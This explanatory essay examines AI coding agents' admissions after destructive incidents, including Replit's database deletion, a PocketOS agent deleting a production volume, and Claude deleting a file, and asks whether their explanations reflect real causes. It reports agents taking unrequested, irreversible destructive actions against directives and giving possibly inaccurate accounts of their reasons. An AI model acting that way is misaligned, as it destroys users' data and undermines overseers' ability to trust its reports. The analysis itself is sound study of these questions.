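| What the agent wrote | What a full session log could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it ran a destructive command | The command and its output | Nothing important |
| Replit: it ignored the directive | The directive was in the context when the command ran | Whether the directive had any influence on the model |
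| Replit: it panicked | The queries returned nothing and the agent skipped its usual checks | Whether anything like panic took place |
| PocketOS: nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages contain no such request | Nothing important |
| PocketOS: it didn't read Railway's documentation | The agent never opened the relevant pages | Nothing important |
| PocketOS: it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Any reasoning text written before the command | Whether the model had any expectation about this |

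Replit's agent blamed panic, but in the same admission it mentioned the database toolkit's reassuring message. If it acted on that message, it was mistaken, which isn't the same as panicking. Both explanations could be partly true, but they are hard to reconcile, and a reader can't choose between them from the admission alone.

"Panicked" could still usefully describe the agent's behaviour. People who panic tend to act quickly and skip precautions. A researcher with the saved session could restart it many times from just after the empty queries, then do the same with normal data in place of the empty results. If the agent ran unchecked risky commands far more often after the empty results, the word would be accurate in that sense. That would not show that the agent felt anything, or that its admission came from observing its own state.

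"I guessed" is more plausible because it fits what happened. The agent was working in staging, it deleted a production volume, and Crane reports no sign that it checked first. But the word "guessed" may have come from the agent's instructions. Its answer opens by quoting a rule, in capital letters and with an expletive, that it must never guess, and then says it did exactly that. A model with that rule in its context would naturally describe its mistake as a guess when asked to explain it.

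The agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. "I guessed that it was only staging" implies that it had a belief about this and didn't check it. If it had no such belief, the accurate answer would be "I didn't consider it", and the remedy would be different, because a rule to verify guesses only helps an agent that notices it is guessing. Reasoning text from before the deletion could show which happened, but Crane's post doesn't include any.

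Crane also reads more into the answer than it contains. He writes that the agent listed the safety rules it was given and admitted to breaking every one. The only system rule the agent quotes in full forbids destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than one, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it supplied that reading after the deletion. The four items it then lists under "every principle I was given" describe its mistakes, and only the first two resemble rules it had quoted.

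The answer was still of some use. Crane could have learned from it that the agent had no instruction to delete anything, hadn't looked up how volumes work and hadn't checked the volume's identity. He could use those statements to find the right places in the log.

### How much can an agent know about its own reasons?

An agent can know something about why it acted, because it can at least read the record of what it was trying to do. Sometimes it uses that record without being asked. One of the Hacker News commenters described a session in which Claude set out to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file. Claude then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file without the user intervening.

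This correction is better evidence than an apology given on demand, because nobody had suggested that anything was wrong. The agent compared its action with its task and found they didn't match. But both were in its context, so an attentive outsider could have done the same. The commenter also thought Claude had picked the wrong command for the repair, and that the repair worked only because the agent had been told to save its work after every step.

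A model may also have access to more than the text, because it generates each new token using internal values that it computed while processing the earlier text. Those values could carry some information about why it chose a particular command, and that information could influence what it writes when someone asks. So the claim that a model can't have any inside knowledge of its own reasons is too strong. For any given admission, it remains unclear whether the model used such information or composed a plausible story from the transcript.

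Some features of commercial agents make it less likely that a model can access what it computed when it acted. If the harness has compacted the conversation, the model is reading a summary, and the values it computed for the original text are no longer available. The model that answers may also not be the one that acted. Replit's agent used two models, so one could have run the command and the other could have written that it panicked. In the Cursor case on Windows, a subagent ran the command, so the main agent would have had to rely on what the subagent passed back to answer questions about it.

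An experimenter could test whether a model has real access to the causes of its behaviour by creating a cause that doesn't appear in the transcript. She might train the model to prefer deletion whenever it meets mismatched credentials, without ever stating this preference in words. She then lets it delete something and asks why. She also gives the transcript to a copy of the model without this training and asks it to explain the first model's behaviour. If the trained model names the hidden preference in 30 of 100 runs and the copy suggests it in 5, the difference would be evidence of some such access. But the trained model would still have missed the real cause in 70 runs, so any single explanation from it would need other support.

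### What to ask after a deletion

When files have just disappeared, it's better to start by asking the agent which commands it ran and what each one returned than by asking "Why did you do it?" The user can then compare the answer with the log. The agent can search a long session faster than a person can, and an error in its list is easy to spot.

Asking an agent what caused a mistake is sometimes useful. One programmer in the Hacker News thread has Claude summarise what went wrong and add a rule to its standing instructions to prevent a repeat. He reports mixed success, and says the agent becomes more unpredictable as these rules accumulate. A proposed cause is worth keeping if a rule based on it prevents the mistake in later sessions, and users can test this whether or not the agent's explanation was sincere.

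It is also safer not to let the same agent attempt the repair straight away, because an agent that wrongly treats a folder as existing will plan its recovery around it. After reading Gemini's transcript, Vanlightly wasn't sure he would want such an agent even to try, in case it did more damage.

The user should get a second opinion on whether the data is gone. Lemkin and Crane both recovered data that had seemed lost. The developer whose Mac was wiped did not, so a confident claim that the files must still exist needs checking too. The company that stores the data, or a specialist who can examine the drive, can answer much more reliably than the agent that deleted it.
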